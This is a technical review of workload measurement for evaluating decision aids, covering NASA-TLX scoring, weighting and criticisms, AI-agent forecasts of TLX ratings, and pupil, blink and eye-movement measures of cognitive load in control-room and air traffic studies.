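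- They kept time pressure (as "temporal demand"), performance and frustration.

They also dropped the overall workload scale, since a combination of the other ratings could replace it. A reduced set of scales predicted overall workload almost as well as the original nine. They could not test the split into mental and physical demand on these data, because nobody had rated the two separately.

Hart and Staveland decided to use at most six subscales before choosing which ones, because they wanted a questionnaire short enough for people to answer during real operations. Babaei and colleagues object that Hart and Staveland chose the subscales by correlation and not from a theory of attention. This is true, so the NASA-TLX mostly measures whatever people already had in mind when they rated "workload".

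In the first validation study, six men performed 13 tasks. Their ratings on the six subscales explained 86% of the variation in their ratings of overall workload. In a separate study, people rated the same tasks twice, four weeks apart, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

### The six questions

| Subscale | What the person rates | Rating of 0 | Rating of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
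| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning and other physical activity it took | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt from the pace of the task | Low | High |
| Performance | How well they think they met the goals, and how satisfied they are with that | Good | Poor |
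| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | Low | High |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt | Low | High |

For each question, the person marks a position on a line. Hart and Staveland used an unmarked 12-centimetre line and converted the position to a number. A common version has 21 marks, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

The "good" end of the Performance scale counts as 0, the opposite of what many people expect. An operator who saves the methanol tank and is pleased with the result should mark that end. Hart and Staveland chose this direction because good performance usually goes with lower workload. They saw that people giving their ratings aloud might get confused, since most people associate a high number with doing well. In *Tipping the Scales*, a dissertation on the design of the questionnaire, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed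 scale does lead to confusion and wrong answers.

One such mistake can matter in a small study. If someone who did well gives 90 instead of 10, the average of their six ratings rises by about 13 points. Researchers can look for participants who fixed every fault but rated their performance as poor. Some of them will be perfectionists who meant the rating, so it is better to ask them than to correct it without checking.

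### From ratings to a score

The simplest score is the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX. The original method also gives each subscale a weight. Six subscales form 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and for each pair the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A subscale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The score is then:

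weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose an operator gives these answers after a plant emergency:

| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 870 |

The weighted score is 870 ÷ 15 = 58, and the raw score is 270 ÷ 6 = 45. The raw score is lower partly because it gives physical demand, which was rated only 10, a weight of one sixth, whereas the weighted score gives it a weight of zero.

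If a decision aid reduced this operator's frustration from 35 to 5 and changed nothing else, the weighted score would fall by 2 points, to 56, and the raw score by 5, to 40. If the aid instead reduced mental demand by 30 points, the weighted score would fall by 10 and the raw score again by 5. It is therefore unsurprising that the aided group in the formaldehyde plant study reported less frustration but had about the same total.

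A weighted score can also change when the ratings stay the same. If the operator gave frustration a weight of 5 and mental demand a weight of 1, the ratings in the table would produce a score of 49 instead of 58. A researcher who collects new weights for the aided condition could therefore find an apparent 9-point reduction in workload even if the ratings were identical. Collecting one set of weights and using it for both conditions avoids this. Hart and Staveland allow one set for a group of similar tasks, although they warn that a subscale's importance may depend on how demanding the task is.

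Instructions differ on whether the weights or the ratings come first. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) puts the ratings first. Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) describes collecting the weights at the beginning of a study, but her 1988 chapter with Staveland suggested collecting them after the task, when people know what made it demanding. In either order, the first set of answers may influence the second, so researchers should report which order they used.

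### What counts as a high score

Two collections of published results indicate what scores are typical. Babaei and colleagues report that Hertzum (2021) reviewed 556 papers and found scores spread evenly around an average of 42. Grier (2015) collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.21 to 88.5. Two groups in Grier's collection had nothing to do but wait and scored 12.0 and 14.8, so a score near zero is not a realistic target for a decision aid.

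The operator's raw score of 45 is ordinary by Hertzum's average and the weighted score of 58 is fairly high, though both describe the same person doing the same task. Scores can therefore be compared with published ones only if both come from the same version of the questionnaire. Some researchers add up the six ratings instead of averaging them, which gives a maximum of 600, and others use 7-point scales. Averages also differ between fields and between laboratory and everyday settings, so results from a similar task are a better guide than the overall average.

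No score marks the point at which a person is overloaded. Hart calls such a point a "redline" and wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from finding one that would work across tasks. This is partly because people rate a task relative to others they have in mind, including the one they just finished. An operator may rate the same alarm 40 after a harder scenario and 60 after an easier one. A team could set a limit for its own control room by adding alarms until operators start making mistakes and noting their ratings at that point, but the limit would apply only to similar operators doing similar work.

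Ratios between scores are also misleading, because the scale has no true zero and its steps may not be equal. A score of 80 therefore does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes which found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so the same increase in workload changes the rating more in some parts of the scale than in others.

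### Do the weights help?

Researchers leave out the weights more often than any other part of the questionnaire, and *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) explains what is wrong with them. Respondents must choose the more important subscale in every pair, so they cannot say that two matter equally. Someone who answers consistently always ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The least important subscale therefore drops out of the score, even if it matters almost as much as the rest. The most important one can never count for more than a third of the score (5 ÷ 15), even if it alone made the task hard.

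People can give two subscales equal weight only by contradicting themselves, for example by choosing effort over frustration, frustration over performance, and performance over effort. The procedure does not warn them when they do this by accident.

Virtanen and colleagues tried two replacements with 20 fighter pilots. In the Swing method, the pilot gives the most important subscale 100 points and each of the others anything from 0 to 99. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the pilot compares every pair but also says how much more important one subscale is, on a scale from 1 to 9. Sixteen of the pilots then rated simulated air combat missions, 715 sets of ratings in all. The average scores were:

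| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 50.32 |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | 49.85 |
| Swing | 47.02 |
| Raw TLX | 43.00 |

Under the original method, every pilot gave one subscale a weight of zero. With Swing weights, that subscale would have made up as much as 13% of a pilot's score. The original method's limit of one third on any weight also seemed to matter, since 17 of the 20 pilots reached it, but the two replacement methods gave conflicting results for those pilots. Under the Analytic Hierarchy Process, 16 of the 17 gave some subscale more than a third of the total weight, while under Swing the highest weights for the 17 were only 0.20 to 0.29. The choice of method changes the score, but the experiment can't show which score is right, because nobody knows the pilots' true workload.

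Most of the gap between the raw and weighted averages probably comes from physical demand. Mansikka and Virtanen's *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (2026) reports an average rating of about 14 for physical demand across 711 simulator missions, compared with 41 to 55 for the other five subscales. Leaving out physical demand would raise the raw average from 43 to 49 without any weighting.

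The usual response to these problems is to use the raw TLX. Hart found 29 studies that compared it with the weighted score. Some found the raw score more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Virtanen and colleagues think the raw score is justified only when the six subscales matter about equally, which they clearly don't for someone sitting at a screen.

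The original argument for weights was that they reduce variation between people's scores. In Hart and Staveland's 16 experiments, weighted scores varied between people 20% less on average than a single rating of overall workload. Babaei and colleagues cite an analysis in which Nygren attributes this improvement to averaging several ratings, not to the weights. Hart and Staveland's data only partly support this, because a plain average varied less than the single rating, but a weighted average varied even less.

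Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights because they show which sources of workload mattered to each person. They had people use the NASA-TLX to rate the experience of filling it in. The weighted version took a median of 156 seconds and had a median frustration rating of 70, compared with 81 seconds and 40 for the raw version. Only 17 people were in these two groups, so the figures are rough, but the added frustration is likely to put researchers off using the weights.

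The raw TLX is the sensible choice for most evaluations of decision aids. Participants rate both conditions on the same six scales, and researchers can report each subscale next to the total. Those who want to know which kind of demand mattered most could still collect weights once and report them separately.

### Can six different ratings make one number?

A deeper objection to both the raw and weighted scores is that researchers who average ratings of mental demand and frustration must assume that 10 points on one scale are equivalent to 10 points on the other. Nothing in the questionnaire ensures this.

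For example, suppose one aid gets 60 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, while another gets 40 and 45. The averages are 40 and 42.5, so the first aid seems to impose slightly less workload. But the ratings alone don't show whether a step on one scale represents as much workload as a step on the other. If a step on the frustration scale represents only half as much as a step on the mental demand scale, the second aid imposes less workload.

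Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, tested what kind of measurement the subscales provide. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between scores represent equal differences in what is measured. On an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, only the order is meaningful. They found that researchers can usually treat each subscale as interval when analysing groups, but only as ordinal when analysing individuals. They concluded that both ways of combining the subscales are meaningless and recommended analysing the six separately.

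Hart and Staveland conceded some of this in 1988, when they wrote that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data". Their practical defence was that the ratings changed reliably when the experimenters changed the task. Hart later answered a related complaint, that the subscales correlate with one another, by saying that they all measure some aspect of the same thing. If she is right, adding them is more reasonable than it looks, because each partly repeats the measurement of the others. But a correlation doesn't show that the steps on a scale are equal, so it doesn't fully answer Bolton and colleagues.

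Their objection matters most when an aid lowers some ratings and raises others. If all six fall, any sensible combination of them falls too. But a suggestion box that saves an operator some searching may also irritate them by blinking, and the total then depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weigh mental demand against frustration.

Analysing the subscales separately has drawbacks. With six independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. Researchers can correct for this by using a stricter level for each test, about 0.8% for six, but they then need more participants to detect the same effect. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also point out that a result for one subscale applies only to that subscale. Babaei and colleagues go further and call the overall score essential for any claim about mental workload, arguing that the subscales are correlates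 of workload and not parts of it. That is hard to reconcile with the advice from Bolton and colleagues. Before collecting data, researchers can decide which comparison will test their hypothesis. They can then publish all six subscale averages so that readers can see how each contributes to the overall score.

### Lines, boxes and rounding

Researchers use different versions of the questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues found that even NASA's website had offered versions with different labels at the ends of the scales, and one that described 7-point scales. In a sample of 75 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, 14 used modified scales. Only five reported whether participants answered on paper, on a computer or in some other way.

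The way ratings are collected and rounded affects the scores. In an early comparison by Hart and Staveland, people gave ratings 7 points higher on a computer than on paper for the same tasks. A study that used paper forms for the unaided condition and a tablet for the aided one could therefore make a useless aid look harmful. *Design Matters* (2025), a short conference paper, warns that the lack of a standard design and standard rounding may bias results. In a dissertation, Taylor found that the response format and rounding both changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format may also affect which differences are statistically significant.

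To fit the 21-step scale, a researcher rounds a mark at 47 to 45. Hart and Staveland would probably not have worried much about losing those 2 points, because they doubted that people can make such fine distinctions and cited a recommendation of 10 to 20 steps. They also had some reassurance about format, since computer ratings were higher than paper ratings but followed almost the same pattern across tasks, with a correlation of 0.94. A comparison between two conditions should therefore be valid with most layouts if the layout stays the same throughout, but a comparison with a score published by someone else may not be.

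### Do people rate the load or the task?

Another criticism, associated with McKendrick and Cherry, is that people rate how difficult a task was rather than how much load it put on them. The two can differ. For example, an operator who finds a fault very difficult may give up and accept whatever the aid suggests, and so do little work.

Hart and Staveland's figures make the criticism plausible. Ratings of task difficulty explained 69% of the variation in ratings of overall workload, more than any other component. Hart and Staveland knew that the demands of a task differ from the effort a person makes, and the questionnaire has separate subscales for them. In principle, the operator who gave up should report high mental demand and low effort. In the validation study, however, ratings of mental demand and effort had a correlation of 0.76, so people who rated one high tended to rate the other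 high too.

A decision aid can save effort without making the fault any simpler, so if participants rate the difficulty of the fault instead of their own work, the aid will seem to have had no effect. The instructions can help by asking participants to rate what they had to do themselves. A large gap between the mental demand and effort ratings is also worth reporting, because a total score would hide it.

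### A test on a typing task

Babaei and colleagues make the broadest case against routine use of the NASA-TLX. They found that researchers handle it loosely. The 75 CHI papers they reviewed used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measures, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Only 16 papers reported whether they had used weights, and two treated the mental demand subscale alone as a measure of workload.

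They also ran an experiment to test whether the questionnaire works on an ordinary computer task. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the data from 98. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up one after another, and the participant pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Each group stayed lit for 1,000 milliseconds in the easy version and 500 in the hard one, and each participant used only one version. Everyone typed twice, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one. After each round, participants filled in the raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 questions about specific demands such as short-term memory.

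The results were mostly discouraging:

- The average raw TLX score was 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19).
- The other questionnaire did not detect a difference either.
- The two questionnaires had a correlation of only 0.23, although both are supposed to measure workload.
- Higher TLX scores went with slightly worse typing performance, with a correlation of −0.23.

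The TLX was more consistent. Answers to its six questions tended to agree with one another, and average scores hardly differed between the two rounds (49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one). People apparently managed to rate the typing without including the memory task, but the researchers note that an insensitive questionnaire would give the same result.

The first finding is weakened by the possibility that the two groups gave similar ratings because the two versions were about equally demanding. The researchers checked that the hard version was harder by counting how many times the highlight moved for each character typed, which was 5.64 times in the easy version and 11.81 in the hard one. But the highlight moved every 0.5 seconds in the hard version and every second in the easy one, so a character took about 5.9 seconds in the hard version and 5.6 in the easy one.

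Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that participants also had nothing to compare their version with. Hart and Staveland had warned about this and recommended showing people examples of easy and hard tasks before they give any ratings.

The questionnaire did better in a study where each person rated several versions of a task. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or question a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did one of these tasks in an ordinary version and two versions designed to be more demanding. For example, one version of the website hid product names until the mouse was over them. People rated the demanding versions significantly higher in all six comparisons, by 3 to 13 points on the 100-point scale. These were also ordinary computer tasks, so Babaei and colleagues' result doesn't show that the NASA-TLX fails on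 such tasks in general. Finding no difference is weak evidence when a different group rates each version.

### The case for keeping it

Hart's 2006 survey is the main evidence on the other side. She reviewed 550 studies, about a quarter of which examined automation, decision aids and similar systems, and concluded that the questionnaire was easy to use and reliably sensitive to changes that mattered. The survey is large, but Hart was judging her own instrument, and she says the studies were not a random sample. Journals also tend to publish experiments that find differences. Hart points out that when a study finds none, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or the workload was the same.

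De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, offers a more philosophical defence. On this view, workload is a useful summary, like a credit score, rather than something in the head that a questionnaire measures. It should be judged by whether it predicts anything people care about. This greatly weakens the objection about adding unlike scales, because a formula can predict well without matching any real quantity.

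In the typing experiment, NASA-TLX scores predicted performance poorly. Hart would not expect them to do much better, because people can keep up their performance by working harder, which is her reason for measuring workload as well as performance. But if the score isn't meant to predict performance, its defenders have to say what it should predict. For a decision aid, that could be whether operators stop using the aid after a month, or how well they cope when a second alarm arrives. The NASA-TLX may not predict these outcomes either. Agreement with measures such as pupil size would also support the score. A study that reports only a lower score doesn't test any of this.

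De Winter is critical of how the questionnaire became dominant. He found no sign that researchers had gradually improved it, and attributed its success to a Matthew effect, in which something popular becomes more popular because many people already use it. Of the 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, only two used anything other than the NASA-TLX. One benefit of this popularity is that researchers can compare a new result with many older ones, but they lose much of this benefit when they change the scales without saying so.

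### Shorter versions

Researchers have adapted the questionnaire for surgery, driving and virtual reality, and some have removed questions. Mansikka and Virtanen tested how many questions they could remove for fighter pilots in simulators, where physical demand is low. They recalculated the scores from 711 completed questionnaires using fewer subscales. The average of five subscales, without physical demand, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full raw score. The average of three (mental demand, temporal demand and frustration) had a correlation of 0.83. They recommend the three-question version when time is short.

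These correlations are bound to be high because the short score is part of the full score. Five of the six numbers in the first comparison are identical. A better test would compare the short version with an independent measure, such as heart rate or errors, as Mansikka and Virtanen suggest for future work. The choice of the three questions also needs checking, because the paper's text names mental demand and effort as the highest-rated subscales, but its table shows frustration as the highest and effort as the second lowest.

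Dropping the physical demand question is fairly safe in a study of people at a desk, as long as researchers don't compare the total with published six-question scores. In the example above, dropping it would raise the operator's raw score from 45 to 52. Dropping effort or performance is riskier when evaluating a decision aid. These two formed a separate group in the pilots' ratings, so the remaining questions would not replace them, and effort is one of the things an aid is supposed to reduce. The full questionnaire takes a minute, so shortening it is worthwhile in the middle of a simulated battle but hardly after a 15-minute laboratory scenario.

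### Ratings forecast by AI agents

Kuo and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether an AI agent can predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone attempts a task, an approach they call Synthetic TLX. Their agents, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated ratings for the same emails, websites and chatbot conversations that the human participants had worked with. Some agents only read the task materials, while others carried out the task first. The researchers also varied whether the agent answered as an AI estimating a person's workload or imagined being the person.

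Agents that imagined being a person and did the task gave the best results. In the chatbot task, their average ratings correlated with those of the human participants at up to 0.834. This figure is less impressive than it seems because the researchers calculated it over 54 averages covering all six subscales, so an agent could do fairly well just by knowing that talking to a chatbot takes more mental than physical work.

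The agents did worse on the harder test of comparing versions of a task. They correctly rated both demanding versions of each task above the ordinary one. On the shopping website, however, people found hunting for badly placed information more demanding than dealing with extra rules about what they could buy, with average scores of 33 and 26. The best agents reversed the order, scoring them 25 and 31. Their explanations never mentioned that product names were hidden until the mouse was over them.

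The agents' absolute scores were also far off on some tasks. People gave the ordinary email task an average of 48, while the best agents predicted about 10. The researchers could reduce such errors by adjusting the agents' scores to fit human ratings, but the adjustment requires human ratings. They also measured the improvement on the same data they used for the adjustment, which makes it look larger than it would be on a new task.

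Kuo and colleagues suggest using forecasts to improve a prototype before testing it on people, not to replace human participants. They advise caution when using forecasts to compare two different changes to the same design. A team choosing between two layouts for a suggestion box would need to make that comparison, so it would still have to ask operators.

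## Pupil size and blinks as signs of cognitive load

People fill in the NASA-TLX after a task, so their ratings can't show which moments were hard. An eye tracker can also record pupil width many times a second, along with every blink, without interrupting anyone. Pupils widen when people think hard, so their width can indicate cognitive load. But they respond far more strongly to light, and a decision aid usually changes what is on the screen, which can change its brightness.

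### Why the pupil widens with effort

Two muscles in the iris control pupil size. One circles the pupil and tightens to shrink it, while the other pulls it open from the outside. *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018) links the effect of mental effort on pupil size to the part of the nervous system involved in alertness and the fight-or-flight response. A small brain area called the locus coeruleus is especially active when a person is alert. It activates the muscle that opens the pupil and inhibits the nerve cells that would close it. Researchers don't fully understand the purpose of this widening. Wider pupils make the image less sharp but faint things easier to detect, so widening may help an alert person notice things.

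The pupil's diameter ranges from about 2 to 8 mm, but mental effort changes it by less than that. *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants* reports that the largest responses are about 20% of the starting size, or 0.8 mm for a 4 mm pupil, and occur one to two seconds after the person sees or hears something demanding.

The pupil starts to respond to light after about 0.2 seconds and reaches its smallest size within about 1.5 seconds, but recovery can take many seconds. An operator who glances at a white document may therefore still have small pupils after returning to a dark alarm list.

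Pupil size seems to reflect effort, not just task difficulty. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, reviewed experiments on updating memory, switching between tasks and holding back responses. Harder tasks typically produced wider pupils, but wider pupils were not consistently linked to better or worse performance. The reviewers argue that effort explains this pattern. If they are right, pupil size could show that an aid reduces effort even when the fault itself is no simpler, a reduction that NASA-TLX ratings may miss.

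A small pupil does not necessarily indicate low cognitive load. *A Multimodal Approach to Measuring Listening Effort*, a review, notes that the pupil response does not rise steadily as listening gets harder, perhaps because people stop trying when they can't follow. An operator who has given up on a fault could have the same pupil size as one who finds it easy. Emotion, caffeine, alcohol and lack of sleep also affect the pupil, according to *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, as does physical exertion, according to *Pupil size variations correlate with physical effort perception*.

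### Baseline correction

Pupil size varies between people and drifts over time, so researchers usually analyse the change from a baseline. They take the baseline from a short period just before the event of interest, such as an alarm. *PupEyes*, which presents software for processing eye-tracking data, gives the two common formulas:

subtractive: corrected size = pupil size − baseline

divisive: corrected size = pupil size ÷ baseline

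Suppose an operator's pupil averages 4.0 mm before an alarm and 4.3 mm after it. The subtractive result is 0.3 mm, and the divisive result is 1.075, an increase of 7.5%. Now suppose a drooping eyelid makes the tracker record a baseline of 1.0 mm. The subtractive result becomes 3.3 mm, 11 times the correct value. The divisive result becomes 4.3, an increase of 330%, which is 44 times the correct increase.

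Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018) warn in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data* that although baseline correction makes real effects easier to detect, blinks and lost data during the baseline can distort the result, especially when the correction divides pupil size by the baseline. With good recordings, the choice of formula may hardly matter. In *Comparing methods for the analysis of pupillary response*, Attard-Johnson, Ó Ciardha and Bindemann (2018) analysed people's responses to sexual images in four ways, including with baseline correction and with no correction, and got nearly identical results. Checking the baseline for blinks is probably more important than choosing a formula.

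Baselines in published studies last from 400 milliseconds to 10 seconds, according to *Pupillary Responses for Cognitive Load Measurement to Classify Difficulty Levels*, a study of an educational video game. People often look at a plain grey screen while the baseline is recorded. This works well when the pictures that follow are equally bright, but the light from a video game changes constantly, as does the light from a control room display. A baseline corrects for differences in pupil size between people, but not for differences in brightness between the aided and unaided conditions.

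### Keeping the light constant

The safest solution is to show the same display in every condition and change only what the person has to think about. Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, recommend this because almost everything about an image affects pupil size, including its colour, its movement and where its bright parts are. When the images have to differ, they suggest matching at least the average brightness and contrast.

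One example is *Contextual decoupling in color preference*, a study of how people judge wall colours in pictures of a workshop. The researchers adjusted the pictures so the average brightness of the wall stayed within 2% of a reference picture. They also kept the room lighting, monitor brightness and viewing distance constant, and used the last two seconds of a grey screen as the baseline.

Mathôt and Vilotijević give further advice that suits short laboratory trials better than control rooms. Participants should keep their eyes in the same place, because the camera records a narrower pupil when the eye turns away from it. For two or three seconds after the event of interest, nothing else should happen and participants shouldn't respond, since even pressing a key widens the pupil. An operator dealing with a plant emergency has to look around, click and type throughout.

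### How an aid can change the pupil by itself

A researcher who ignores the screen's brightness can mistake an increase in cognitive load for a decrease. Suppose a developer adds a white suggestion box to a dark control screen. If the light from the box shrinks an operator's pupils by 0.5 mm and the extra work of checking the suggestions widens them by 0.2 mm, the pupils end up 0.3 mm smaller with the aid, even though it increased cognitive load.

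Researchers can just as easily make the opposite error and conclude that an aid adds load when it does not. Without an aid, an operator may spend most of an emergency reading procedures on a white background. If the aid shows its advice in a dark panel, the operator looks there and the pupils widen because the panel is darker. This can happen even when the whole screen emits the same amount of light in both conditions, because the pupil responds most to brightness near the centre of vision.

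Attention can change pupil size even when the eyes don't move. Mathôt describes an experiment in which participants looked at the middle of a screen that was bright on one side and dark on the other. Their pupils were smaller when they attended to the bright side. Such effects are small, from less than 1% to about 5% of pupil size, but effort can produce changes that small too. A box that blinks when its advice changes, as in the formaldehyde plant, can also affect pupil size because any visual change can make the pupil shrink.

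Researchers can reduce these problems by putting an empty panel of the same brightness in the unaided condition, but participants have no reason to look at an empty panel for long. Researchers can also ask each participant to look at every part of the display without a task, which shows how much the light alone changes that person's pupils. If pupil size differs between panels by as much as the supposed effect of the aid, the pupil result is weak evidence of a change in cognitive load.

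### Measures meant to resist the light problem

Some researchers ignore the average size of the pupil and analyse its rapid fluctuations. The oldest well-known method is the Index of Cognitive Activity, which the psychologist Sandra Marshall patented in 2000. Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, give the steps:

1. Record pupil size at a high rate, in their case 250 Hz.
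2. Remove blinks and unusually fast or large eye movements, and fill each gap with a straight line between the values on either side.
3. Apply wavelet analysis, a mathematical method that separates rapid changes from slow ones and shows when each occurred.
4. Count how many times per second a rapid change exceeds a statistical threshold.

Measuring the index requires better equipment than measuring pupil size does. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, a study of problem solving, notes that 20 measurements a second are enough to compare average pupil size between conditions.

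The reasoning behind the index is sensible, because a constantly brighter screen keeps the pupil smaller but shouldn't cause many sudden bursts of widening. It is less clear what happens when someone keeps looking back and forth between a white panel and a dark one, since each shift in gaze can set off a new response to light.

Marshall and Bartels report that the index rose with the number of digits people had to remember, as ordinary pupil size does. They work for a company that sells eye-tracking services, so independent evidence would be more convincing.

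Andrew Duchowski and colleagues later introduced the Index of Pupillary Activity (2018) and the Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity (2020), which also use the frequency of the pupil's fluctuations. Jin, Bai and colleagues, in *Decoding Cognitive Load*, describe these indices as less sensitive to light and viewing angle than pupil diameter. They used both, along with fixations, blinks and saccades, to distinguish two kinds of load in 21 people. In one task, people remembered recent letters, and in the other they searched for an icon among distractors. The best classifier identified the task correctly 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The room was windowless with controlled lighting, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the indices work in changing light.

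### Blinks, fixations and saccades

Researchers disagree about whether people blink more or less under load. Jin and colleagues say that people blink less often. Pogliano, Colavincenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Operator Workload from Oculometric Data in High-Demand Environments*, say that blink rate may increase with fatigue, stress or mental demand. Both claims could be true of different tasks. Blinking can make an operator miss something on a fast-moving display, but not during mental arithmetic. If a study treats any change in blink rate as a sign of load, neither an increase nor a decrease can count against that interpretation, so researchers should state the direction they expect beforehand.

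Longer fixations are supposed to show that people need more time to process what they see. Jin and colleagues also treat more frequent fixations as a sign of load, because people make more of them when searching. But fixations can't become both longer and more frequent by much, since someone who makes three 300-millisecond fixations a second already spends 90% of the time fixating. An aid can also change fixations simply by replacing a graph with text.

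Saccades reportedly become faster or larger under load, particularly in driving. However, longer saccades are normally faster regardless of mental load. If an aid's panel is on the far side of the screen, operators will make longer and faster saccades to reach it, which could be mistaken for a sign of load. Comparing only saccades of similar length would avoid this mistake.

### The refinery study

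Noah and Rothrock, in *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload*, tested 48 control room operators from a large oil refinery. The operators watched an overview of a simulated crude oil process and clicked on any gauge that changed. They also did an unrelated task on another monitor, which kept them busy. Each operator completed an easier scenario with an average of 28 abnormal events and a harder one with 47. Both lasted nine minutes, and half the operators did the harder one first.

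Pupils were larger in the harder scenario, but NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the harder and easier scenarios. The scores did differ by order, with higher workload in the first scenario people completed than in the second, and pupils were also larger in the first. Noah and Rothrock concluded that pupil size was the more sensitive measure.

The comparison between pupil size and the NASA-TLX is less fair than it looks. The researchers averaged pupil size for each second of the task, and their statistical test seems to treat these averages as separate observations. The test has 448 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information), although 48 people doing two scenarios each provide only 96 results. Pupil size in one second also strongly predicts pupil size in the next, so treating the averages as independent makes a difference look much more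 certain than it is. The NASA-TLX scores were not inflated in this way. The operators also moved their eyes between three monitors, and the paper describes no control for brightness, which affects pupil size.

The blink results describe changes over time rather than differences between the scenarios. Operators blinked more in the first two or three minutes, which the researchers attributed to stress as the operators got used to the task. Blinks rose sharply again at about six minutes, when the simulation froze and the operators answered eight questions about the situation. The questions may have been demanding, or the operators may have blinked more because they no longer had moving gauges to watch.

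### The air traffic study

Marshall and Bartels compared ratings, eye measures and a computer model in a simplified air traffic control task. Their 16 participants were experienced video game players, not air traffic controllers. They had to accept, welcome and transfer aircraft crossing the airspace, and lost points for mistakes and delays. The number of aircraft was the same at all three levels of difficulty, but the time available fell from 11.5 minutes to 6.5.

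In half the scenarios, a simple decision aid changed the colour of any aircraft that needed attention, and the colour showed which action it needed. In the other half, participants had to rely mainly on text messages. With the aid, they averaged 0.54 errors instead of 9.55, gave lower NASA-TLX ratings, and spent 23% of their time looking at the messages instead of 38%.

The Index of Cognitive Activity, however, showed no predictable pattern in the aided condition. Many of the bursts in pupil size came while people were looking at the centre of the radar screen, where little important happened. Marshall and Bartels believed the task no longer required much thought. Two participants fell asleep. When an aid makes a task this easy, a pupil measure may mostly pick up daydreaming. The researchers left the aided condition out of their comparison of workload measures, so the study can't show whether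 the index measures the benefit of an aid.

In the unaided condition, the researchers compared the index with NASA-TLX ratings and with predictions from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The model simulated each participant's actions and estimated workload from the share of time spent on important tasks.

| Unaided condition | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average NASA-TLX rating | 2.67 | 3.80 | 4.88 |
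| Average Index of Cognitive Activity | 0.391 | 0.393 | 0.414 |
| Average model prediction | 0.512 | 0.546 | 0.586 |
| Correlation of index with NASA-TLX | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Correlation of model with NASA-TLX | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Correlation of index with model | −0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

All three averages rose with difficulty. But at any one level, people who gave higher ratings did not tend to have a higher index or model prediction. If anything, the correlations were negative, but none was statistically significant, and 16 people are too few to estimate them well.

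Marshall and Bartels then calculated the average number of aircraft waiting for a response during each person's session. They divided this backlog by the person's index score, and the result correlated at 0.82 with NASA-TLX ratings at the hardest level. They concluded that people were rating how well their effort kept up with the task, not the effort itself. This is plausible, but they came up with the ratio after seeing the unexpected correlations. The pupil measures also explained little of the variation in ratings beyond what the backlog explained. Differences between participants alone explained 35% of the variation, adding the backlog raised this to 88%, and adding the pupil measures raised it to 92%.

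### Why the measures disagree

Workload ratings and average pupil size weight the moments of a task differently. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, point out that people have to combine many memories into one rating, and that the hardest moments can have too much influence. Average pupil size gives every second equal weight. If an operator's pupils widen by 0.4 mm during one very difficult minute of a 15-minute scenario, the average rises by less than 0.03 mm, though the operator may remember little else. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by asking for ratings more often or by analysing pupil size around particular events.

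The measures may also respond to different things. Marshall and Bartels found that moments with a high index made up about the same share of the task at every level of difficulty. The harder levels required the same thinking in less time. The NASA-TLX includes a rating of time pressure, which helps explain why its scores rose more clearly.

Matthews and colleagues trace the problem to a 1988 paper by Yeh and Wickens on cases where workload ratings and performance diverge. Ratings are more sensitive to the number of tasks a person has to do than to how much those tasks compete for the same mental resources. An aid that adds one more thing to read could therefore raise ratings even if it makes the main decision much easier.

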